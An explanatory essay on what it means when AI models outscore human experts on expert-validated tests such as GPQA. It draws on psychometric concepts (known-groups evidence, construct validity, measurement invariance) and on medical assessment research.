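# Interpreting AI systems that outscore human experts on expert-validated tests

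## Expert-validated tests and the AI systems that now outscore experts

An expert-validated test is one that people trust at least partly because experts score higher on it than novices do. Medical schools use such tests, and AI developers use them as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. Since 2024, AI systems have outscored specialists on several of these tests. It is unclear what those scores show about the systems, because the evidence that the tests work comes from human test-takers, and a model may reach its answers differently than people do.

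The science benchmark GPQA (*Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark*) is a convenient example because its makers measured the gap in scores between specialists and other people. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in late 2023. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each has four possible answers, so blind guessing earns about 25%.

### How GPQA's makers wrote and checked the questions

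Specialists wrote the questions. Another specialist in the same field tried to answer each question and commented on it. The team allowed one round of revision, and then a further specialist tried to answer the question. Three non-specialists also attempted each one. NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, written by one of the test's makers, puts the cost at about $120,000, not counting the author's salary. The team paid almost $100 an hour on average, and each question took roughly two hours of paid time.

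The non-specialists were doctoral candidates in other fields, not laypeople, according to *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical essay from From the New World. They could search the web, and the team offered large bonuses for correct answers. They spent more than 35 minutes on the average question. If a chemist fails a physics question under those conditions, the cause is not a lack of effort, general cleverness or access to a search engine.

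In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview, Rein says a major motive for designing GPQA this way was scalable oversight, the problem of how people can trust a system's work when they lack the expertise to check it. To study this, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can tell whether the overseer got them right. The overseer must also be unable to find the answers alone, even with time and the internet. Agreement among specialists is evidence that a question has a correct answer, and failure among skilled non-specialists is evidence that the answer can't simply be looked up. GPQA's design therefore had little to do with ranking AI systems and was largely meant to support experiments on supervision. Every major AI laboratory now uses it to measure capability, and the gap between specialists and non-specialists that suited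 it to those experiments has become a reason to trust it as a capability measure.

The specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, and the non-specialists 34%. A specialist who disagrees with the writer may have found a bad question or may be wrong, so the team read all the specialists' responses. In a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had explicitly described their own mistake. Discounting those mistakes brings agreement to 74% (65 plus a quarter of the remaining 35). The other 26% comes from a mixture of faulty questions and mistakes the specialists didn't acknowledge, and nobody knows the proportions.

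One example of a faulty question is a physics question that drew complaints on Twitter. It asks for the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state. These are matrices that describe what a noisy process does to a state, so they belong to processes rather than states, as the second specialist to check the question pointed out. A coefficient was also wrong. Yet the first specialist had agreed with the writer, admitted a careless mistake, and remarked that a solver could skip the calculation and eliminate the options that break certain mathematical conditions. A physicist who later contacted the team could also identify the right answer from general properties that any valid answer must have. So a person with the right training can earn the point on a faulty question without doing the derivation it seems to require.

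Most published AI scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The team included a question only if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. The NYU post estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the true figure is near the top of that range. The remaining worry is that a specialist sometimes picks the writer's answer for a wrong reason.

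### How people and models have scored

The best model at GPQA's release scored 39%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of tests on which AI has passed human experts. That was slightly more than the non-specialists scored using web searches, but far less than the specialists scored.

The specialists' lead lasted less than a year. In September 2024 OpenAI tested its new model o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on the Diamond questions, and recruited people with PhDs to answer them too. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question. The recruits scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' press report *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI called o1 the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark,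 but cautioned that it was only "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Its scores also varied by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry.

The recruits' score is a better baseline for Diamond than the familiar 65%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks model scores, applies the 65% to the Diamond questions, but the makers computed it on all the questions they had collected, including disputed ones. Fresh PhD holders can miss three in ten of the questions that passed the filter because it kept a question when the particular people who checked it did well, and two experts in the same subfield can know different things.

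In 2025 xAI reported a score of 87.5% for Grok 4, and OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the test itself on the best available model from each of eight developers. It measured 87.0% for Grok 4 and 84.5% for GPT-5, and found no significant difference from the published figures for any of the eight models, so inflated reporting does not explain the rise.

By September 2026 the leading models had almost no room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. The comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 96.0% for that model, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, about seven questions short of full marks. Only a handful of questions separates one leading model from another, and evaluators now largely treat the test as outdated. The evaluation company Vals AI has archived its leaderboard,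 *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test among its "legacy" evaluations.

"Outscoring the experts" here means only that a model's answers match those of the specialists who wrote the answer key more often than the recruited PhD holders' answers do.

Errors in the answer key also limit what the last few points of a score can show. The NYU post's author suggests treating the rate of expert agreement as a ceiling. Once a model's accuracy exceeds the share of sound questions, further gains come largely from predicting question writers' mistakes. The ceiling would be 74% on the complete set. It is probably much higher on Diamond, and Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Epoch AI that found the large majority of Diamond questions valid. Lucky guesses aside, a score of 96% means that either no more than about one Diamond question in 25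 is faulty, or the models are choosing the writer's intended answer on some of the faulty ones. Physicists could do the same on the Kraus question, so this doesn't prove the models are using a trick, but guessing the writer's intent is a different skill from getting the science right.

### Constructs, validity arguments and five kinds of evidence

A construct is the ability or quality that a test's makers want to measure, such as clinical reasoning. People who cite GPQA disagree about its construct. The NYU post describes it as knowledge and reasoning in the three sciences, and OpenAI describes it as expertise in them. From the New World argues that high scores show information retrieval beyond the reach of existing search engines, and that GPQA does not test reasoning at all. A score of 96% could be good evidence of a system's ability to retrieve information but poor evidence of its ability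 to reason.

This vagueness is common among AI benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The reviewers looked for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. About a fifth of the articles did not define what that was. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. GPQA, which used paid specialists and non-specialists, is among the better documented benchmarks, so whatever is hard to interpret about its scores is likely to be harder to interpret on other benchmarks.

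Psychologists and educators have a more developed way of handling the problem, set out mainly in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American professional bodies, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly published the 2014 edition. The textbook *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* describes the *Standards* as one of the most authoritative sources in the social sciences. Under the *Standards*, validity belongs to a proposed interpretation of scores for a particular use, not to the test itself. A validity argument is the chain of reasons and evidence that leads from a score to a stated interpretation or use. Using GPQA as material for oversight experiments requires one validity argument, and using it to measure scientific ability requires another. Concluding from a GPQA score that a model can do a chemist's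 job requires a third, much longer argument.

The *Standards* distinguish five kinds of evidence that can go into a validity argument.

- Evidence from test content concerns whether the questions represent the construct. Specialists wrote GPQA's questions, which helps. But scientific expertise also includes designing an experiment and noticing that a result looks wrong, and multiple-choice questions sample those abilities thinly at best.
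- Evidence from response processes concerns what test-takers do to arrive at an answer. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, note that interest in the subject is as old as the idea of validity, although the *Standards* were late to list it as a separate kind of evidence. GPQA has a little of it, because the team read the specialists' explanations. To find out how often a specialist was right for the wrong reason, the NYU post's author could think of only one method, which was to have writers and specialists sit down and talk through every question.
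- Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the questions relate to one another as the construct implies. If GPQA measures a single scientific ability, a single score makes sense. The 28 points between o1's physics and chemistry scores give some reason for doubt, though the chemistry questions may just be harder.
- Evidence from relations to other variables concerns whether scores go together with the things they ought to go together with: results on similar tests, later performance, membership of a group.
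- Evidence from the consequences of testing concerns what happens when people act on the scores. This is a live matter for biology benchmarks, whose results feed into judgements about whether a model is dangerous.

The gap between experts' and novices' scores is usually called known-groups evidence, because the test separates groups that people already believed to differ in the construct. GPQA is a clear example, with experts scoring 65% and novices 34%. Known-groups evidence is one kind of evidence from relations to other variables. Another is criterion evidence, which shows that scores predict performance on some task outside the test. A test can easily have one without the other. The GPQA gap doesn't show whether the people who did well on the test are also better researchers.

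Apart from o1's subject scores, this evidence about GPQA comes from people, not models. Both groups in the comparison were people, and people wrote the explanations that the team read.

### Two readings of a score above the experts

The 96% score could mean that the model knows the science and reasons with it as the experts do, but better and across more fields. If so, it should also do well on other tasks for which people would consult someone who is good at GPQA, such as answering questions in a different format or solving laboratory problems that don't come with four answer options.

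The other reading is that the test measures something different when a model takes it. The questions still separate human specialists from non-specialists, but a model might earn its points through broader recall than any person has, or by using regularities in how people write wrong answers. Its score would then be weak evidence that it has an expert's other abilities. The retrieval argument in From the New World is one version of this view. The same two readings are possible for tests of clinical reasoning on which models have outscored physicians. Both may also be partly true of one model on one test, for example if one fits the physics questions and the other fits the chemistry questions.

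Some people who build benchmarks do not think that how a model reaches an answer matters for its own sake. In the Transcript Desk interview, Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, says that her group worries less about whether a model does things "the right way". She argues that if the tasks are realistic, varied and absent from the training data, a model that completes them from start to finish must have the underlying abilities. Rein likewise cares more about how well a model's abilities generalise than about whether it works as people do. He concedes, though, that someone who treats the model as a black box may believe they are measuring an ability when the model has found a shortcut. Barnes also recalls that a few years ago models scored at PhD level on benchmarks but were not much help to people who tried to use them. On this view, we can choose between the two readings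 by seeing how models perform on work that was not in the test. GPQA, however, meets few of Barnes's conditions, because it is public and narrow, and its multiple-choice questions are very different from a scientist's ordinary work.

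## What a gap between experts and novices shows about a test taken by people

GPQA's makers tried their questions on people who knew the subject and people who didn't. Medical educators often run this kind of known-groups study. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe a review of 417 studies of simulation-based tests, in which trainees work on a mannequin or a computer model instead of a patient. Researchers compared experts with novices in 306 of the studies (73%), and in 138 of those they offered no other evidence that the test worked. Only 128 of the 417 studies related scores to a separate measure. Cook and Hatala suspect that researchers favour the comparison partly because the data are easy to get. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, a review from October 2026, still counts a link between scores and training level as one sign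 of a stronger study.

### How a known-groups study works

To choose the groups, researchers need a reason, independent of the test, to believe that one group has more of what the test is meant to measure than the other. In chess, they can use Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against one another. Most fields have nothing comparable, and McAbee (2018) complains that researchers on expertise often decide arbitrarily who counts as an expert. In medicine, they mostly go by training or job title. Some senior doctors are mediocre, so a smaller gap than expected may reflect a poor choice of experts rather than a poor test, though researchers could use that to excuse any disappointing result.

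Next, the researcher predicts how the groups will score. The simplest prediction is that experts will score higher, but a more careful researcher predicts an order across several levels of training and names the parts of the test that should separate them. The groups then take the test under the same conditions, ideally with raters who don't know who belongs to which group. The groups are usually small, and researchers can't randomly assign people to years of surgical training. Searston lists both problems among the common features of research on experts.

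*Simulation-based assessment of upper abdominal ultrasound skills* (2024) reports a clear gap between novices and experts on a simulator test. The novices' median score was 25.7% (range 8.1% to 40.5%), and the experts' was 85.1% (range 56.8% to 91.9%). The researchers set the pass mark at 50.9%, where the two groups' score distributions cross. Every expert passed and every novice failed.

A gap of 59 percentage points on one test isn't comparable with a gap of 59 points on another, because scores may bunch together on one and spread out on the other. Researchers therefore usually report the standardized mean difference, d:

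d = (mean expert score − mean novice score) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean within each group. For groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula is s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2). If d is 2, the average expert scores two pooled standard deviations above the average novice.

It is easier to picture the chance that a randomly chosen expert outscores a randomly chosen novice. McGraw and Wong proposed this statistic in 1992, and Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching note, works through it. Suppose that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, s. The difference between one random expert's score and one random novice's score then also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the gap between the groups, and its standard deviation is s√2, because the variances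 of the two scores add up. The expert is ahead whenever this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For d = 2, d/√2 is about 1.41, and Φ(1.41) is about 92%. Men's and women's heights differ by almost exactly this much. In the figures that McGraw and Wong used, young men averaged 69.7 inches and young women 64.3, so a random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, yet it gives only about 72%. The novice would come out ahead in more than a quarter of the pairs.

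The formula depends on scores following bell curves. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated thousands of pairs of samples and found that the probability statistic could be substantially biased, particularly when scores were skewed or when one group's scores were more spread out than the other's. This is a realistic concern for expert groups, whose scores can pile up near the top of the scale. Researchers can avoid the assumption by comparing every expert with every novice and counting how often the expert scores higher. In the abdominal ultrasound study, the expert scored higher in 100% of pairs, since the worst expert beat the best novice.

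GPQA's 31-point gap has no d in this sense. Specialists answered questions in their own fields and non-specialists answered questions outside theirs, so there are no whole-test scores from which to calculate a standard deviation.

The size of a gap also depends on how much the researchers' chosen groups differ in experience. *Can virtual-reality simulation ensure transthoracic echocardiography skills before trainees examine patients?* (2022) describes a heart-ultrasound test taken by novices, intermediates and experienced physicians. The experienced physicians beat the novices on every measure. They also obtained better views of the heart than the intermediates did in two simulated cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

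Radkowitsch, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, built a simulation in which the participant plays an internist, reads a patient's file, asks a simulated radiologist for a scan and gives a diagnosis. The radiologist rejects requests that leave out relevant information. They tested 45 medical students in the middle of their course, 28 more advanced students and 25 practising doctors. The doctors and the advanced students both did better than the less advanced students on diagnostic accuracy, efficiency and information sharing, but the doctors did not differ significantly from the advanced students on any of the three. Easy cases partly explain this, since up to 94% of participants got the final diagnosis right on three of the five. But the paper also cites a recurrent finding in medical education that intermediates diagnose as accurately as experts and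 differ from them mainly in efficiency. So a test can separate beginners from everyone else and still be poor at ranking people near the top, which is the range where AI systems are now compared with people.

### Why a found gap adds little

Cook and Hatala summarise an argument that David Cook, an education researcher at the Mayo Clinic, made at greater length in 2015. Experts differ from novices in many ways. If the experts score higher, any of those differences could be the reason, and the gap does not show which one. Researchers call this problem confounding.

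Cook and Hatala imagine a test that is meant to measure suturing but actually measures only sterile technique. An investigator gives it to third-year medical students and to attending physicians, the senior doctors in an American hospital. The attendings score much higher because they are better at sterile technique, and the investigator concludes that the test measures suturing. The mistake is obvious only because the example stipulates what the test measures, whereas a real investigator would have just the scores. Critics call this the "grey hair index", a phrase that Radkowitsch and colleagues repeat. Senior doctors are also more likely to have grey hair, so a count of grey hairs would pass a known-groups study of clinical skill.

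Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, had raised much the same difficulty about research into what expertise consists of. Over three decades, researchers had credited expert doctors with mental scripts of typical illnesses, decision trees, a sense of how likely each symptom is in each disease, and a more abstract vocabulary for describing symptoms. Norman conjectured that experts simply know more about everything in their field. If so, a researcher who looks for a difference between experts and novices in one kind of knowledge will tend to find it. That kind of knowledge can't be central to expertise without such a difference, but finding one doesn't show that the knowledge is central.

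Finding no gap between experts and novices is far more informative than finding one. If attendings do no better than students on a suturing test, either the test is badly flawed or attendings don't suture better than students, which few people would believe.

Some invented numbers make the asymmetry easier to see. Suppose a new test is equally likely to measure suturing, something else attendings do better, or nothing that comes with experience. Suppose also that a gap has a 95% chance of appearing in either of the first two cases and a 5% chance in the third. The probability that the test measures suturing then rises from 33% to 49% if the gap appears, and falls to about 5% if it doesn't. Repeating the study with more students and attendings cannot raise the probability above 50%, because each new gap is equally strong evidence that the test measures something else attendings do better.

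This is why Cook concluded that confirming an expected difference "adds little to the validity argument", and that such comparisons are most interesting when they fail, or when they reveal a difference between groups that ought to be equal. Researchers can therefore learn more by comparing groups that are alike in most other respects. GPQA partly did this by using doctoral candidates in other fields as its non-specialists. They presumably resembled the specialists in general ability, schooling and exam practice, so these can't easily explain the gap. But chemists also know the vocabulary of chemistry, its standard facts, its ways of reasoning and the sort of question chemists like to set better than physicists do, and any of these could contribute to the gap. The gap can't settle whether GPQA tests reasoning or the retrieval of information, because specialists are better than outsiders at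 both.

### What the comparison is still good for

Cook told researchers to understand the limits of these comparisons, not to stop making them. They are most useful as an early check on a new test. In the invented example, finding the gap cut the probability that the test measured nothing related to experience from 33% to under 3%. The comparison also takes far less time and money than following trainees into the clinic to see whether high scorers treat patients better. There is little point in starting that longer study if the test can't distinguish students from senior doctors.

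Radkowitsch and colleagues defend the comparison on different grounds. They built their simulation to compare groups of students who had been taught in different ways, not to grade individuals. They accept that the gap does not show that the simulation measures the intended construct, but they argue that it does show that the simulation can detect differences in competence between groups, which is what their experiments require. This defence is fair for such a limited use, although calling the difference "competence" assumes a little more than the comparison can establish. If the doctors did better only because they had filled in real radiology requests before, the simulation would be detecting familiarity with the form.

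The results from Radkowitsch and colleagues also show that a score can separate groups without measuring individuals reliably. Their information-sharing score separated the less advanced students from the other two groups, but its Cronbach's alpha was only 0.33. This statistic is close to 1 when people who do well on one case also do well on the others. With a value this low, a participant's success with one patient was a poor guide to their success with the next. Averaging over a group removes much of that noise, but a claim about one AI model concerns a single test-taker, so their defence of group comparisons does not cover it.

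### When novices outscore experts

When experts have scored below novices on a test, researchers have usually doubted the test. Some early cases involved memory. As Norman recounts, chess experts who see a typical mid-game position for five seconds can recall where about 80% of the pieces stood, and this recall was the best single measure of chess expertise. In the 1980s researchers tried to find a similar link in medicine, using patient data, and failed much more often than they succeeded. In *Expert-Novice Differences in Memory*, students, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and internists read case histories, made diagnoses and then took three kinds of memory test. The students consistently outperformed the internists.

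Norman took such failures as evidence that recall is a poor measure of medical expertise, not that students are better doctors. A chess player has to keep track of every piece, but a doctor gains little from remembering every detail about a patient. Kidney medicine may be an exception. Its specialists have to work out complicated relationships among laboratory values, and some studies in the field found that experts remembered those values better.

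Thoroughness was also a poor measure of expertise. Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) compared students at several stages with practising doctors and found that most measures of how they worked through a case were unrelated to their level of training. The quality of their diagnoses and treatment plans did rise with training, but the only measure of process that rose concerned the content of their diagnostic hypotheses. Norman explains that experts thought of better hypotheses, but did not think of more of them or reach them sooner.

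Many medical schools grade students with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move between stations and carry out a task at each, often an interview with an actor who plays a patient. An examiner may score them with a checklist of things to ask or do, or with a global rating, an overall judgement of the performance. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians on two psychiatry stations. The physicians had the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

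The way a checklist awards points can explain the reversal. A candidate earns a point for asking each listed question and usually loses nothing for asking an irrelevant one. A clerk who works through a memorised list will therefore collect most of the points. A physician who suspects the right diagnosis within a few minutes asks the few questions that would distinguish it from the alternatives, and misses the points for listed questions there was good reason to skip. Students seem to understand this. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023) cites work by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on a broader rating. A rubric, the list of what earns points in an open-ended answer, can favour an AI system's long answers for the same reason.

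Evidence on how experts interview gives this explanation only weak support. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) classified every utterance in videotaped interviews by three groups of the same sizes. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the experts said. Much of the rest was empathic comments, explanations and summaries, which earn no marks on a checklist that counts only questions. However, the differences between the groups were small, and only the pattern of summaries differed significantly.

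Later work has also undermined the general claim that checklists can't register growing expertise. Wood and Pugh, at the University of Ottawa, point out that the claim rests mainly on those two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of a nine-station exam for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had rating-scale scores that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations both rose equally, and Wood and Pugh concluded that checklists were as sensitive to training as rating scales at most stations. The checklist's format may matter too. Most checklists allow only yes or no for each item, but *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), a study of 45 physicians, used one that scored each item on a five-point scale, and both it and a global rating separated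 levels of expertise.

The Ottawa study included no practising physicians, so its results don't refute the 1999 finding. Checklist scores could rise throughout residency as trainees become more thorough, then fall years later once doctors have learned what to leave out. The reversal that Hodges and colleagues found is well documented, but it covers only two stations in one specialty, so it doesn't prove that checklists in general penalise experts.

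As their title indicates, they blamed the checklists, not the physicians. A sceptic could reply that the physicians had grown careless and that the examiners' global ratings rewarded a confident manner. To answer this, researchers would need a third measure, such as whether the physicians' patients fare better. In practice, people side with the physicians because they have strong reasons outside the exam to think that family physicians do the job better than clerks.

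Outscoring the experts is a long-standing reason to question a test, but it doesn't prove that the test is bad. How strongly the result counts against the test depends on what people already know about the higher scorers. People know a lot about medical students but much less about a new AI model, so they can't dismiss or accept the model's higher score as readily.

### Scores above the expert range

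A score can be above the experts' average and still within their range. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, half of the experts beat the average, and about 16% beat it by more than one standard deviation. On the abdominal ultrasound test, a score of 88% would exceed the median expert's but fall short of the best expert's 91.9%. Headlines that a model has "beaten the experts" often refer only to the experts' average.

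A score of 98% on the same test would be harder to interpret, because nobody in the study scored that high. The researchers learned that people who score around 85% tend to be experienced and people who score around 25% tend not to be, but they learned nothing about what it takes to get from 92% to 98%. They didn't need to, because they were using the two groups to set a pass mark of 50.9%, and everyone near the top scored well above that.

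A gap between experts and novices doesn't show what a score above the experts' means, as two imaginary exams illustrate. In both, senior doctors average 80% and students 40%. On the first, the senior doctors lose points on difficult cases that require better judgement than most of them have. On the second, they lose points on routine questions that they sensibly skip. A known-groups study would give the same result for both exams, yet a score of 98% would suggest exceptional judgement on the first and little more than exceptional thoroughness on the second. A candidate with 98% on the second might even have worse judgement than the senior doctors and have made up for it with routine points. Some of the highest points on GPQA may also reflect something other than expertise, because a candidate can earn the point for a faulty question by guessing what its writer had in mind.

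Comparisons among experts would be more useful here than comparisons between experts and novices. If doctors who score 90% treat patients better than doctors who score 70%, the test probably still measures something worthwhile at the upper end, and perhaps slightly beyond it. A known-groups study can't supply this evidence, because it treats the experts as a single group. In the radiology simulation, the advanced students matched the practising doctors, which suggests that scores can stop rising with experience well before the top of the human range. Even a strong relationship between experts' scores and how well they treat patients would only cover the scores that experts reach.

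## Why evidence gathered from people need not hold for a model

People routinely use test scores to infer abilities that the tests didn't measure. A hospital that hires a doctor with excellent exam marks also expects good judgement on the ward, even if the exam covered little besides medical facts. This inference usually works for people, but whether it also works for an AI model depends on why it works for people.

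### Inferring judgement from a test of knowledge

A hypothetical profession needs two skills, factual knowledge (K) and practical judgement (J). Experts average +1 on both skills, and novices average −1. Within each group, scores on each skill follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. K and J are uncorrelated within each group, so the most knowledgeable experts have, on average, no better judgement than other experts. The two groups are equal in size.

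A test of knowledge (K) alone separates these groups with d = 2, and so would a test of judgement (J). If a researcher measured both skills in everyone, the correlation between them would be 0.5, entirely because the groups differ. Among experts alone the correlation is zero, so the knowledge test does not predict which experts have better judgement, though the combined result could suggest that it does.

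Now suppose someone scores +3 on K. To estimate this person's judgement, start with the chance that they are an expert. At a score of K, the experts' bell curve is e^(2K) times as high as the novices'. For K = 3 that is about 403, so the odds are 403 to 1, or about 99.8%, that the person is an expert. Experts average +1 on J and novices −1, so

expected J = 0.9975 × (+1) + 0.0025 × (−1) ≈ +0.995

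The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score on K | Chance of being an expert | Expected J |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | −0.76 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| +1 | 88% | +0.76 |
| +3 | 99.8% | +0.995 |
| +5 | over 99.9% | +1.00 |

The estimate of J levels off because K changes it only by changing the chance that the person is an expert. Someone who scores +5 knows far more than almost any expert, but has the same expected judgement as someone who scores +3. Individuals also vary around the estimate, so about 16% of people who score +3 have J below zero.

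If a model also scores +3, the same calculation doesn't apply, because it relied on the test-taker being either an expert or a novice, and the model is neither. Experts in this example have good judgement because their training raised both skills together, as when young doctors learn facts and see patients during the same years. The model's developers raised its K by other means, and the data on people don't show how that affected its J, which could be −1, +1 or +4.

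The inference can also fail for people. A memory champion who spent a year memorising medical textbooks but never met a patient might have a K of +3 and a novice's judgement. The table would be badly wrong about this person because it describes people who learned in the usual way.

Models may still have good judgement. The example assumes that knowledge doesn't improve judgement, but in a real profession it may improve it a lot. If K and J had a correlation of 0.6 within each group, a person who scored +3 would have an expected J of about +2.2. If the knowledge itself improved people's judgement, it might improve a model's too. But the correlation might instead arise because hard-working doctors both read more and think harder about their cases, and then it need not hold for a model. Models also learn from experts' writing, which contains plenty of judgement as well as facts. These are reasonable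 grounds for hope, but judgement has to be measured in models to know whether they have it.

### How test-takers reach their answers

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people who solve the same questions by different methods. In *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer* (1996), Embretson used a distinction she had introduced in 1983. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve a test's questions. *Nomothetic span* concerns how scores on the test relate to other measures on which people differ, such as other test scores. Embretson argued that nomothetic span depends on construct representation, so if people solve two tests in different ways, their scores on the two tests should correlate with different abilities.

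Embretson's own example was spatial ability. In a typical question, the test-taker sees an unfolded pattern and picks the solid object it would make. Some people fold the pattern in their heads, while others put the shapes into words or rule out options with mismatched features. On an established test, many of the wrong options had visible mismatches, so people could eliminate them without folding the pattern mentally. Embretson had designed a second test with the same type of question but with wrong options that people could not eliminate this way.

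She randomly assigned 209 undergraduates to start with one test or the other, then gave all of them eight more tests of spatial and verbal ability. She concluded that verbal ability contributed substantially less to scores on the redesigned test, but the evidence for this is somewhat indirect. One of the eight tests involved translating symbols into language, and its raw correlations with the two spatial tests were almost the same, at 0.41 for the established test and 0.44 for the redesigned one. The difference appeared only in a statistical model that separated the spatial and verbal contributions to each score.

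Embretson's argument applies directly to AI models. If a model solves a test's questions by a different method from people, there is no particular reason to expect its scores to correlate with the same skills that people's scores do. They still might, since different methods can depend on the same underlying ability.

Researchers therefore need to know how test-takers arrive at their answers, which correlations between people's scores can't show. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, recommend experiments that alter features of a question, mathematical models of what makes questions hard, and eye tracking. In their example, people solve a quantitative reasoning test mainly by using information in the wrong options, so their scores would not support claims about general reasoning even if every answer were correct. The physicists who answered GPQA's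 faulty Kraus question by eliminating impossible options did something similar, although they needed a good deal of physics to do so.

### Whether the ability causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler account of validity than the one in the *Standards*. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They thought prevailing theory focused too much on correlations and too little on causes.

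On Borsboom and colleagues' account, a count of grey hairs is not a valid test of clinical skill, because becoming more skilled doesn't turn anyone's hair grey. The knowledge test in the imaginary profession relates to judgement in the same way. It separates experts from novices and its scores correlate with J, but if only someone's judgement improved, their score would not change. On this account, it was never a valid test of judgement, even for people. Employers could use it as one only because professional training happened to produce both knowledge and judgement.

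*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, applies this account to AI. A model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future" on an anxiety questionnaire. But anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have anything equivalent. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving models such questionnaires to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

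Attributing scientific knowledge to a model is less troubling than attributing anxiety to it. If a model correctly answers physics questions it has never seen, most people would accept that it knows some physics. It is harder to tell whether reasoning or recall produced the answers. On the causal account, calling GPQA a test of reasoning requires showing that better reasoning would raise a model's score.

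Borsboom and colleagues disagree with the *Standards* about what validity is, but on both accounts, evidence gathered from people need not hold for a model. Under the *Standards*, "this model reasons like an expert" is a new interpretation of the score and needs its own evidence. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, validity depends on what causes the answers, and a model's answers may have different causes from a person's.

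### When the same score means the same thing in two groups

Even among people, the same test can measure different things in different groups. Yang and Embretson describe a quantitative reasoning test that depends too heavily on language. For people who are less fluent in that language, it measures fluency more than reasoning, so two people who reason equally well can get quite different scores.

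Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. Test-takers with the same level of the construct must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues give a formal definition that dates from 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the test-taker's true level of the construct, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation must hold at every level of ξ. It means that once you know a test-taker's true level, learning their group doesn't change your prediction of their score.

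To check this, researchers usually assume that the score on each question i depends on the construct in a simple way:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The baseline αᵢ is the expected score of a test-taker whose level of the construct is zero. The loading λᵢ is the number of points each extra unit of the construct adds, and εᵢ is random noise. Invariance fails if the baselines or loadings differ between groups.

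Suppose that, ignoring noise, people's total scores on an exam follow X = 50 + 10ξ, where ξ is ability, so a person at level 2 scores 70. If models' scores follow X = 70 + 10ξ, a model at level 0 also scores 70. The loadings are the same, so a ten-point gap between two models still means one unit of ability, but any comparison between a model and a person is off by 20 points in the model's favor. If models' scores instead follow X = 90 + ξ, every model scores around 90 almost regardless of its ability, and a model at level 0 beats a person at level 3, who scores 80.

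*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires equal loadings and equal intercepts (or thresholds, for ordinal answers) across humans and models before anyone interprets a direct comparison of their scores.

One model's score cannot show whether invariance holds. The loading is defined as

λᵢ = Cov(Xᵢ, ξ) / Var(ξ)

which is the degree to which scores and the construct vary together, divided by how much the construct varies. A single model has a single level of the construct, so nothing varies and the fraction is zero over zero. Running the model a thousand times wouldn't help, because the variation between runs is only noise. Nor would a longer test. GPQA Diamond gives 198 answers from which to estimate 198 baselines, 198 loadings and the model's level, a total of 397 unknown numbers. A score of 96% fits a very able model that finds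 the same questions hard as people do. It fits equally well with a less able model for which these questions happen to be easy.

Lin treats invariance as inapplicable to a study that describes only one model. But the claim that o1 has more scientific expertise than PhD holders compares a model with people, so it depends on invariance, and o1's answers can't provide the evidence for it.

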